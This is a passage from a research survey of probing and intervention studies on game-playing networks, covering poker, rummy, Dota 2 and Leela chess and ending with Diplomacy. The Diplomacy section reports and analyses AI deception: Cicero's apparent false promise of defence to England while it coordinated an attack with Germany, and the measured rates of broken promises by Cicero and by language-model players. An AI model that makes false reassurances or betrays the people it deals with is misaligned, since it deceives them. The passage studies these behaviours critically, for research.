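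Kamel and colleagues did not probe for the bluffing frequencies in the generated data, which would have been a more relevant target. Such a probe might have found little, because the generator gave the players new habits in every hand. The network therefore had at most one hand from which to judge each player, and one bet is weak evidence, as the example of the cautious player and the bluffer shows. Keeping the same six players together for a hundred hands would give the network enough evidence to judge their habits and a reason to use it.

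### A rummy opponent's hand

A study of Indian rummy comes closer to testing whether a network infers an opponent's cards. Two players each hold 13 cards and try to arrange them all into runs and sets. On each turn, a player takes either the top card of the face-up discard pile or an unseen card from the deck, then discards one card face up. The opponent sees any card taken from the discard pile. *IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) trained a small network to play this game, first by imitating a program that searches for good moves and then by reinforcement learning against two simpler programs. The network beat the search program in 53.9% of games.

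Mohan then played 6,000 games, 2,000 against each of three programs, and trained a linear probe on the last shared layer of the network to predict which of the 52 cards the opponent held. The test games were separate from the training games. The baseline was a card-counting method that gave equal probability to every card not in the network's own hand or the discard pile. Recall here is the share of the opponent's cards that appear among the 13 cards a method rates most likely.

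| Method | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 24.9% |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% |
| Linear probe | 0.744 | 47.2% |

The probe's AUC rose by 3.4 points. Its recall rose by 9.9 points, so it identified about 6.1 of the opponent's 13 cards instead of 4.8. Mohan concludes that the network has learned to extract information from the opponent's past pickups and discards.

However, the baseline treats a card that an opponent took from the open pile like any other unseen card, even though it is certain to be in their hand until they discard it. The network receives a list of these pickups as input, so the probe may be recovering cards that the network was effectively shown.

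Some rough arithmetic indicates how much this could matter. A recall of 37.3% implies that about 35 cards were unseen on average, since 13/35 is about 37%. If the opponent still holds *k* cards that they visibly picked up, a player who names those and guesses the rest at random will on average identify

*k* + (13 − *k*)² / (35 − *k*)

of the opponent's cards. With *k* = 3 this is 6.1, the same as the probe. The gap in AUC would close even sooner, at about one and a half known cards. Mohan does not report how many such cards the opponents held. There are none at the start of a game, but an average of two or three seems possible, in which case the probe would show no inference beyond remembering pickups.

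Discards could help the baseline further. An opponent who discards the 7 of hearts is less likely to be collecting sevens or neighbouring hearts. A fair comparison would therefore train a linear predictor on the same 527 numbers the network receives, using the same games. If the probe still did better, the network would have made information about the opponent's hand more accessible. Mohan does not report results for an untrained copy of the network either.

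An intervention could then show whether the network uses the information. The researcher could shift the activations along the probe's directions for the 7 and 8 of hearts, as if the opponent held both. The network should become less likely to discard the 6 or 9 of hearts, since either would complete a run for the opponent, and its chance of discarding unrelated cards should hardly change. If it became less likely to discard hearts in general, the edit would have changed something broader than its estimate of those two cards.

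### Other games with hidden information

A probe for an opponent's hidden cards does not always test whether a network reads the opponent. In Skyjo, players try to finish with a low total in a grid of 12 cards, most of which start face down and are hidden even from their owner. *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) compared two agents based on MuZero, a system that plans with a learned model of the game. One was a standard version, and the other also learned to predict who would win and in what order the players would finish, and received an input indicating whose point of view to take. Linear probes predicted the sum of the opponent's face-down cards with an R² of 0.168 in the second agent and no higher than 0 in the standard one. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

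The second agent was also much stronger, winning 75.3% of 1,000 games between the two at its best checkpoint. But the opponent has not seen the face-down cards either, so their choices cannot reveal them the way a bet can. A player can still estimate the hidden total from the number of face-down cards, which is visible to everyone. The average card in the deck is worth about 5 points, so an opponent with eight face-down cards probably has a higher hidden total than one with two. Haile does not compare the probe with a predictor based on this number, which might well do better than 0.168.

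For Hanabi and bridge, designers have often built the estimate of hidden cards into the agent. The *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contains a particularly clear version. In Hanabi, its basic belief about one of a player's own hidden cards is

*B*(card) ∝ (copies not yet seen) × (1 if the hints allow it, 0 if not).

A second version also multiplies by the likelihood of the other players' actions. The first version corresponds to the 30% in the opening example, which comes from the deck alone. The second adds the equivalent of the 80% and 20%, which depend on how a particular player acts. Comparing a probe with both versions would show whether a network did more than count cards.

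*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) instead describes a separate network trained to predict a Hanabi player's own hand. *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network that estimates a partner's cards and passes the estimate to a second network, which chooses the bid. These systems show that such estimates can be useful, but not that a network would form them if trained only to win.

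There seem to be few probing studies of agents without a built-in estimate for Hanabi, bridge, mahjong and Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. A study of Stratego would need an especially careful baseline. The agent in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) receives a record of whether each piece has ever threatened a hidden piece or moved away from a threat. A piece that moves away from a threat is probably worth protecting, so even a simple predictor could learn something about its identity from this input.

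### Poker agents that learn from earlier hands

The opening example calls for an agent that plays many hands against the same opponent and can profit from knowing their habits. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes such an agent for Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. A transformer condenses each finished hand into a vector, then combines these vectors into one for the whole session. Other parts of the network process the current hand. The agent trained against strong and weak past versions of itself and against programs with fixed flaws, such as betting at almost every opportunity or folding almost every hand.

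Murgoci and colleagues hid the earlier hands from the trained agent to measure how much those hands mattered. The table shows the agent's average winnings per hand in big blinds, the standard unit of betting.

| Game and opponents | With earlier hands | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, flawed programs from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new programs | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, flawed programs from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
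| Kuhn, new programs | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The drop to 0.54 big blinds per hand looks more like the loss of useful information than general damage from hiding part of the agent's usual input, because a separate agent that had no access to earlier hands and trained only against past versions of itself won about 0.5 big blinds per hand against the Leduc programs from training. This is good behavioural evidence that the agent adapts to its opponents. A further control would replace the earlier hands with a different opponent's, which should make the agent adapt to the wrong player and win even less.

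Murgoci and colleagues did not probe the session vector, although it is an obvious place to look for a representation of playing style. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) reports that an encoder trained on records of play separated aggressive from passive players among 1,000 random Kuhn poker agents. Aggression there means how often a player bets or raises, which anyone can count from the record. The choice of label for a probe would matter, because bluffing depends on which cards the player bets with.

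Two of the programs that AlphaExploitem trained against show the difference. When nobody has bet yet, one bets only with the highest card and the other only with the lowest. Both bet with one card in three, so counting these bets can't distinguish them, but only the second program's bets are bluffs. The agent can tell them apart from the cards revealed in earlier hands, or from how they respond to its own bets. After declining to bet, the first program always folds if the agent bets, but the second calls when it holds the highest card.

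The same two programs would make a good causal test. When the agent holds the middle card and faces a bet, it should fold against the first program, because calling loses 2 chips and folding loses 1. Against the second, it should call and win 2. A researcher could record the session vector from games against one program and insert it while the agent plays the other, leaving the current hand unchanged. If the vector represents how the opponent bluffs, this should reverse the agent's choice with the middle card, but the agent should still call with the highest card and fold with the lowest.

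## The other side's next moves in chess and Dota 2

A researcher studying a poker network can use the opponent's cards as labels, because they are already on record when the network faces a bet. Plans are harder to label, because a move is recorded only when the player makes it, and an abandoned plan may leave no trace. The best-known studies of future moves use two substitutes, either of which may differ from what the opponent intends. In the video game Dota 2, researchers labelled what later happened, and in chess, they labelled what would happen if both sides played well.

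### Reading OpenAI Five's memory

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, which is protected by towers and other buildings. A game lasts about 40 minutes. OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five by self-play from June 2018 to April 2019. It beat the world champions, OG. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it also won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. A recurrent network controls each of its five characters and carries a memory vector from one moment to the next.

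Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small nonlinear networks to predict events from this memory. Two of the events were the agent's side destroying an enemy building and the enemy destroying one of the agent's. Let *x*ₜ be 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. The label is then

*y*ₜ = max(γ*y*ₜ₊₁, *x*ₜ), where γ = 1 − 1/900.

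The label is 1 just before a building falls and is multiplied by γ for each step further back. Since 256 steps take 34 seconds, a minute is about 450 steps, and the label a minute before the fall is (1 − 1/900)^450, or about 0.61. If two buildings are about to fall, the label is the maximum of their two values, which comes from the building that falls first.

OpenAI Five learned from 34-second slices of play without waiting for games to finish, so an event a minute after the start of a slice fell outside it. For such events, Raiman and colleagues calculated the label from the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice. If the decoder correctly predicts 0.81 there, for an event 26 seconds later, the label at the start of the slice is 0.75 × 0.81, which is again 0.61. If it wrongly predicts 0.4, the label is 0.30. These labels can therefore be inaccurate until the decoder has learned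 to predict well.

A decoder's output also mixes time with probability. An output of 0.61 could mean that a building will certainly fall in a minute or that it has a 61% chance of falling immediately. Raiman and colleagues converted the outputs into yes-or-no predictions, using a threshold they had chosen on 4,000 games, and tested them on 1,000 self-play games. Predictions of the team's own objectives were best at about version 10,000 of the agent, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. They conclude that OpenAI Five planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it.

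The visible state of the game might have been enough for many of these predictions. For example, a badly damaged tower with four enemies beside it will probably fall soon. Raiman and colleagues report no predictor that received only the agent's observations. A fair comparison would be a network of similar size with access to the last few minutes of observations. It would probably predict events ten seconds ahead very well, so the researcher should compare it with the decoder separately at 15, 30, 60 and 90 seconds. The improvement over training is some evidence that the agent learned to keep useful information in memory. But Raiman and colleagues do not say whether they tested every version on the same games, and stronger agents may play more predictable games.

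The label for enemy objectives also differs from the enemy's plan. If the enemy sets out to destroy a tower and the agents drive them off, the label records no event. The better the agents defend, the more enemy plans are missing from the labels. A tower may also fall because the agents chose to give it up, in which case the decoder could predict its fall from the agents' plan rather than the enemy's.

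In self-play, the attackers are copies of the same agent, so a researcher can check this by recording their memory as well. A decoder trained on the attackers' memory would show how settled their plan was a minute before the attack, and one trained on the defenders' memory would show how much of that plan the defenders had inferred. If the attackers' decoder did well but the defenders' did no better than a decoder given only the visible state, the network would be planning attacks without representing the other side's plans. Raiman and colleagues did not make this comparison, or alter the memory to see whether the agents would defend a different building.

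A study of capture the flag used better controls but tested predictions less far ahead. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play in teams of two from screen pixels. They fitted linear probes to 40 yes-or-no questions, each asked about five moments between 20 frames earlier and 20 frames later, and included an untrained agent for comparison. A probe could tell whether both flags were lying away from their bases with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.70 for a weaker agent trained by ordinary self-play. One neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. Both results concern the present, and the probes did particularly well on questions about the past. The agents acted 15 times a second, so 20 frames is at most 1.3 seconds. One question about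 the future was whether the agent would soon be in the opponent's base, which concerns its own movements rather than the opponent's.

### Future moves inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network itself looks ahead when it chooses a move in a single pass, without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate vector for each square of the board. It scores a move from the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, known as the target. The researchers guessed that information about later moves might also be stored on the squares those moves involve.

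They tested this on puzzles with one winning line. In their main example, White first moves a knight to g6, Black replies by taking it with a pawn, and White follows up with checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

The researchers kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, using three conditions. A much smaller version of Leela had to give each of the player's moves a probability of no more than 10%, so simple rules of thumb were unlikely to find them. The full network had to give each of those moves at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because the follow-up would be impossible to predict if the opponent had several good replies.

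Activation patching also needs a second, "corrupted" position to supply the replacement activations. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but barely changed the small network's probability for it, then chose the one that changed the small network's output least. The chosen corruption spoils the combination for a reason that a weak player would miss.

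They then replaced the activations on one square in one layer and measured the fall in the log odds of the winning move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In layer 10, replacing the activations on the follow-up's target square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the corrupted square and the first move's target, averaged only 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%.

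Other experiments traced how Leela uses this information. An attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the follow-up's target square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, far more than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe given the activations and the first move's target identified the follow-up's target with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy. The choice of puzzles makes this result more convincing, since the small network rarely found the follow-up even when given the position in which to play it.

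### The missing reply

The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. This is odd, because the follow-up makes sense only after the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may matter little because it is obvious in these puzzles. Alternatively, removing it may not make the first move look worse, because if Leela no longer accounts for the opponent's best defence, the attack looks at least as good as before.

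Another possible explanation is the method itself, because patching can reveal only information that differs between the two positions. If Black's pawn would take the knight on g6 in both, the activations that represent the capture may be almost the same, and exchanging them will have little effect, however much Leela relies on them. The researchers chose corruptions that barely changed a weak network's output, and the weak network already gave the reply a high probability, so many corruptions probably left the reply unchanged. A better test would use corruptions that change the opponent's best reply.

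In 83% of the puzzles, the reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. The effects of the two moves can't be separated in those puzzles. Jenner and colleagues checked the remaining puzzles and still found little effect from the reply's square.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines. Patching showed effects from the player's third move in the line (the fifth move overall) and weak effects from the fourth (the seventh overall). The opponent's moves had no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles where they landed on squares that no other move in the line used. Probes could still find the squares of the opponent's first two replies with high accuracy. High probe accuracy is weaker evidence for the opponent's moves than for the player's,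 because the puzzles were chosen to have an obvious first reply, and the probe on an untrained network also did relatively well on that reply. The opponent's second reply was harder to decode than the player's move after it, which suggests that Leela represents its own future moves more directly than the opponent's.

Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line of play, using about 600 puzzles in which it gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as expected if it compares them. But the two lines began with different moves by Leela, and the opponent had one predictable reply to each. An opponent model would also have to weigh several replies to the same move, and the rules for selecting puzzles excluded positions that could test this.

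*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer causal evidence that Leela takes the opponent's options into account. The researchers split the activations of a newer Leela network into sparse features, with a method similar to an SAE. One feature marks squares that an opposing rook defends along its row. In their main example, White's queen can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7, because a black knight on g7 blocks the rook that would otherwise defend the pawn. The feature was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. This is only one position, but the drop is what we would expect if the feature marks defended squares. The feature concerns what the rook could do, regardless of who is playing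 Black.

### Look-ahead that does not decide the move

A network may look ahead correctly and still not play the move it found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output layer to the activations at earlier layers to see which move it would have chosen at each. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the winning move was the top choice at an earlier layer but not in the final output. In 87.3% of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead.

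The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. A probe identified the target square of the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and patching that square still had an unusually large effect. Sandmann and colleagues measured how the moves preferred at each layer affected king safety and threats, and found that later layers increasingly favoured safe play. Steering the activations in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

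The training target does not explain these failures, because the search that produces Leela's targets would put 93.1% of its weight on the winning move in these puzzles. The researchers conclude that preferences which are sensible in ordinary games override the solution. The steering result supports this, but the intervention does not only help when Leela has found a solution and overridden it. On a general set of puzzles, it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so a push towards risk will help with many puzzles whether or not Leela had already found the answer. The intervention also made Leela fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved, compared with 519 new successes.

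A network could represent an opponent's likely mistake and still choose moves that don't exploit it. A researcher who looks only at the chosen moves would wrongly conclude that the network lacked the representation.

### The best reply and this opponent's reply

Let *v*(*a*, *b*) be a player's chance of winning after its own move *a* and the opponent's reply *b*. A player who prepares for the best reply chooses the *a* that maximises

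min over *b* of *v*(*a*, *b*).

A player who predicts what this particular opponent will do instead maximises

Σ_b P(*b* | *a*, opponent) × *v*(*a*, *b*).

In the test proposed for Maia-2, the opponent's best reply to the trap can differ from the reply the opponent actually makes. A player who prepares for the best reply never sets the trap, because it then gives only a 30% chance of winning, compared with 55% for the solid move. Against an opponent who always falls for it, the trap gives a 90% chance.

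The two calculations agree whenever the opponent plays the best reply, and Leela's training did little to reward distinguishing them. Its training games came from self-play, and the search that set its targets used a Leela network to choose moves for both sides. The opponent's actual reply was therefore nearly always both the best reply and the one Leela would have made in the opponent's place.

Leela also could not identify its opponent in these experiments. Jenner and colleagues adapted the network to receive only the current board, because corrupting a whole history of positions would have been difficult, and Cruz used the same version. In a given position, its activations are identical whether the opponent is a beginner or a world champion, so they can contain nothing about the opponent's intentions that could not be inferred from the board. The look-ahead results are good evidence that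 Leela computes a line of play for itself, but not that it predicts what an individual opponent will do.

The forgotten puzzles could distinguish two of the remaining possibilities without any retraining. A researcher could go back one move, to a position where Leela can make the mistake that gives the opponent the puzzle. The opponent's best reply to that mistake is the sacrifice, but Leela would play the quiet move in the opponent's place. Leela's activations should therefore encode the sacrifice if it computes best replies, and the quiet move if it assumes the opponent will play as it would. In the first case, altering the activations that encode the sacrifice should also make Leela more likely to make the mistake.

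### A test with opponents who reliably err

To learn the difference between an opponent's best reply and its actual reply, a network needs opponents that make the same mistake every time. Suppose one program always captures the most valuable piece it can, and another always plays a strong engine's choice. The network would play many games against each. Its input would include the record of earlier games against the same opponent, but no label identifying that opponent. It could then play better by learning that the first program accepts every sacrifice.

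The test positions should let the network offer a piece that the opponent ought to refuse. Offering it wins against the program that always captures but worsens the network's position against the engine. The two opponents should reply by moving to different squares. The network should see each position twice, once after games against the capturing program and once after games against the engine.

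The researcher would train a probe for the reply's target square on other positions, where both opponents reply in the same way, so that training doesn't bias it towards either opponent's reply in the test positions. If the network represents only the best reply, the probe should predict the refusal for both opponents in the test positions. If the network represents the actual reply, the prediction should change with the earlier games. An input-only baseline needs the board and the same record of games, because a count of accepted sacrifices might identify the opponent. Leela is a useful control because it receives only the board. If a probe on its activations can tell the two opponents apart, the test data contain a leak.

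While the network plays the engine, the researcher would then insert activations from its earlier games against the capturing program, as in the swap proposed for the poker agent AlphaExploitem. The network should now offer the piece, but it should not change its move where both opponents would reply in the same way. If it starts sacrificing pieces everywhere, the intervention has changed its general tendency to take risks, as the steering in Leela may have done, rather than its prediction of a particular reply.

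Human errors are less regular, but Maia-3 could help find suitable ones. Its largest version correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves, according to Monroe and colleagues, so many positions would be too uncertain to use. The researcher could change only the rating for each position, as Litman did, and keep the positions where Maia-3 confidently predicts one particular mistake at a low rating and the correct reply at a high one. Records of real games would then show whether weak players make that mistake.

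Predicting a mistake is not the same as detecting an intention, because the program that captures everything has no plan to take a knight before the network offers one. A game like Dota 2 is more suitable for studying plans. A programmed enemy team can draw a target tower at random and keep to it unless it meets strong resistance. The label is the tower the team drew, and it remains correct even if the defenders repel the attack. Some teams could also be programmed to walk towards one tower before attacking another. A decoder that only extrapolates their movements would predict the wrong tower, while an agent that had met the same team before could have learned to expect the feint.

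## Promises and betrayals in Diplomacy

Diplomacy players tell each other their plans, and some of what they say is false, whereas a Dota 2 team programmed to pick its target at random never announces the target to its opponents. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 supply centres wins. Each turn, the players first negotiate in private pairs, but no agreement is binding. Everyone then submits orders at the same time, telling each unit to hold, move, support another unit or carry an army across water. Evenly matched units usually block each other, so a player needs a neighbour's support to make progress.

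If Germany promises France that it will stay out of Burgundy, its orders minutes later show whether it kept its word. Chess and poker have no equivalent, because their players don't normally announce a move that a researcher can then check. But the orders don't show whether Germany was lying when it made the promise or changed its mind later, perhaps after talking to Italy. Much of the argument about Cicero, the best-known Diplomacy program, is about this distinction.

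### Cicero's intentions are an input

In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which combines a planner with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

The planner begins by predicting the other players' orders. A network trained to imitate humans estimates how likely a player is to choose each action *a*, given the board and the conversation. The planner then adjusts this probability, τ(*a*), for the player's self-interest:

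P(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ),

where *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected value to that player and λ sets how closely the prediction follows the imitation network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Germany has promised to stay out of Burgundy and the imitation network gives an invasion a probability of 20%. If invading is worth 0.1 more to Germany than staying out, the prediction rises to about 40% with λ = 0.1 and 87% with λ = 0.03. The full method repeats this calculation for both players until their predicted strategies settle.

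Cicero therefore accounts for possible deception only through the probability it gives to orders that would break a promise, and does not separately estimate whether a message is deceptive. In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85% probability that England would withdraw its fleet, but when England instead answered with hostility, it predicted an attack with about 90% probability.

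The planner chooses Cicero's own orders as the best response to these predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit its conversations. Before each message, it also prepares an "intent", which lists Cicero's planned orders and a set of orders for the recipient. Bakhtin and colleagues limited the recipient's orders to reasonably likely ones and had the planner pick those best for Cicero, so that half of the intent is closer to a request than a forecast. The language model receives the intent as text and writes a message to match.

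A researcher can read and change these intentions in the input, so there is no need to search Cicero's activations for them. Changing them also changes what Cicero writes. Experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that did not receive intents.

The human messages used for training came without intents, so the researchers inferred them with a network trained to predict orders from conversations. The orders that players eventually gave were unreliable labels, because some players had lied and others had changed their plans. The training data left out the 5% of turns with the highest "lie score", the estimated probability that a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would follow on the next turn. To label a message, the researchers cut off the conversation just after it and added invented lines in which both players confirmed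 their orders. In a small test, the predicted orders matched the message's content in 97% of cases, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

These intents could serve as labels for a probe. Cicero's language model receives them as input, so the version trained without them is a better model to probe. The probe would also have to outperform a predictor given only the board and conversation. However, the labelling method deliberately assumes that messages are truthful. The labels therefore reflect what players say they will do, which makes them unsuitable for studying lies.

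### Did Cicero lie?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In an online question-and-answer session, the team wrote from its account, MetaAI_Official, that Cicero sometimes fails to follow through because it changes its mind, but does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed this in their survey *AI Deception*. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that England had believed it. They argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because the agreement with Germany came first.

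Cicero's design allows this in several ways. The planner chooses Cicero's orders only for the current turn, and a network that imitates humans fills in the intent for later turns, so a promise about next year may have no plan behind it. An intent is a list of orders for two players, so it can't represent a promise that depends on what a third player does. The language model also sometimes writes messages that contradict its intent, and a filter for such messages caught only 65% of them in a test.

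Another filter is harder to reconcile with Meta's account. It predicts how the other players would respond to each candidate message and blocks those that would make Cicero's planned orders less successful. Bakhtin and colleagues added it to stop Cicero from revealing its attacks to the victims. The filter only screens messages that the language model has already written, but it screens them by their predicted effect on other players. A false reassurance that gets past the first filter would also pass this one, unless it was predicted to make the planned orders less successful.

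Cicero's logs could settle much of the dispute over promises about the current turn. If a message matched the intent behind it but the final orders did not match that intent, Cicero changed its plan. If the message contradicted the intent, it was false when Cicero sent it, though the cause could be an error in generating the text.

### Matching messages to orders

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured broken promises on a larger scale. They ran 24 games in which two to four humans, who knew that some opponents were programs, played against copies of Cicero. The humans entered their planned orders before each round of talks and marked every message they sent or received as truthful or a lie.

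The researchers trained a parser to compare messages with orders. It converts a sentence such as "I'll support you into Sweden" into a structured description of the move. They counted a commitment as broken if the sender's final orders did not include the promised move. They counted persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. They took Cicero's original plan from its logged intents, but do not report using those intents to separate changes of mind from promises that were false from the start.

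| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than the humans did, yet humans suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. Recipients identified only five of the 45 messages that human senders marked as lies to other humans. Humans also marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, about 5% of what they sent to it, compared with 2% of what they sent to each other.

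The figures on commitments are uncertain. About half of the detector's alarms were false, and it missed 29% of the broken commitments in a hand-checked sample. The rates are also per message, not per promise, and Cicero may have made more promises that the parser could check because its messages were more about specific moves than the humans' were. The detector can't catch a human who offers a vague alliance and then attacks. The study is good evidence that Cicero was not unusually treacherous by human standards, but it can't show whether any particular promise was sincere.

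Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero in which three could send messages and four could not. Compared with random messages, the best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, which was not distinguishable from zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games against humans, and the researchers attribute this mainly to tactics. A network that can win through tactics alone gains little from detecting lies, which matters when choosing a network to probe.

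### Offers that are too good to be true

A player can sometimes spot a lie by asking who would gain from it. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector on this idea, using Cicero's estimates of how good a position is for each player. Suppose player *j* proposes that player *i* take action *â*ᵢ and promises to take action *â*ⱼ in return. Let *a*ᵢ be what *i* would otherwise do, and *a*ⱼ what *j* might do instead of keeping the promise. With *u* as the estimated value to a player, the detector calculates three scores:

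- bait, what the recipient gains by accepting a sincere offer: *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ)
- switch, what the recipient loses if the sender breaks the promise: *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)
- edge, what the sender gains from the recipient's trust: *u*ⱼ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) − *u*ⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ).

For example, Germany asks France to move its army out of Burgundy and promises not to move in. Suppose France's position is worth 0.20 if both do as agreed, 0.17 if France stays and Germany keeps its promise, and 0.08 if France leaves and Germany invades. France then gains 0.03 by leaving if Germany keeps its promise (the bait), and ends up 0.12 worse off if Germany breaks it (the switch). If invading is worth 0.26 to Germany when France has left and 0.15 when it hasn't, the edge is 0.11.

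A small neural network combines these scores with a numerical representation of the message's text. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from games between humans, who had labelled 80 of the messages as lies. The network flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, and missed the other 61 lies (precision 0.950, recall 0.238). Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model given the message, the board and Cicero's predicted orders, found 55% of the lies but flagged almost half of all messages.

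With only 20 flags, the detector's true precision could plausibly be from 75% to nearly 100%. On a larger collection of games that included Cicero, human reviewers confirmed 73% of its flags. Those games had no labels for lies, so nobody knows how many lies the detector missed. The training and test messages for the first result also came from the same twelve games, which could have helped the network recognise particular players or conversations. Without a comparison to a version that received only the text, it is hard to tell how much the three scores contributed.

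Of the 61 missed lies, 41 contained no proposal the parser could extract and involved something else, such as false friendship or a made-up excuse. Correcting the parser's errors by hand raised recall only to 0.300. In the one false alarm, Germany could have profited by betraying Russia but kept its promise. The scores measure the temptation to betray, which a player can resist. A probe meant to detect another player's intention to betray should therefore do better than these scores, because a network could represent the temptation without representing the intention.

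### Language models in full Diplomacy

Cicero needed a specialised planner and a large collection of human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) instead presents software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without further training. The software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and gives each model a private diary. In the main benchmark, the model under test played France in 20 games against six copies of a smaller model, Devstral-Small.

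The software records each model's score, its invalid orders and how it rates its relationship with every other power, from enemy to ally. It can also replay one moment many times under different conditions, using about 1/80 of the text full games would need. In the 2025 version of Duffy and colleagues' work, Kimi K2, whose weights are public, scored 40.6, and OpenAI's o3 scored 41.2. Researchers who need access to activations could therefore study a model that played nearly as well as o3.

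One copy of GPT-4o identified promises in France's messages, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. The four models tested broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. These rates are far higher than those in the Cicero study, partly because they are calculated per promise instead of per message. Depending on the model, France broke 10% to 30% of its promises to stay neutral, 60% to 78% of its promises to join an attack, and 66% to 76% of its promises to support another player's units.

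Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand which promises would restrict them most. A simpler explanation is that support orders are difficult, while a promise of neutrality is easy to keep by accident. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the researchers note that invalid support orders were especially common. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that tried to help but got the order wrong could be judged to have betrayed another player.

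The judges may also be unreliable. On 50 messages, three judges agreed 84% of the time, but all three were GPT-4o run with different amounts of randomness, so they could have made the same mistakes. A probing study would be safer using promises about specific moves and checking them with a program.

### Nobody has probed a Diplomacy player

No published study appears to probe or alter a network's activations while it plays Diplomacy. Researchers have either built intentions into the system, as in Cicero, or inferred them from messages and orders. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) tests ways of explaining a Diplomacy network's decisions, but in a version of the game without messages, so players cannot make spoken promises.

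The closest study, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), analyzes the activations of a different model from the one that played the game. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight language model, to play Diplomacy. They then fed Qwen's game records, including its private reasoning, to another model, Gemma 3, and used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Gemma's activations that became more or less active as Qwen's training progressed. The features corresponded to habits such as posing as Napoleon and issuing ultimatums.

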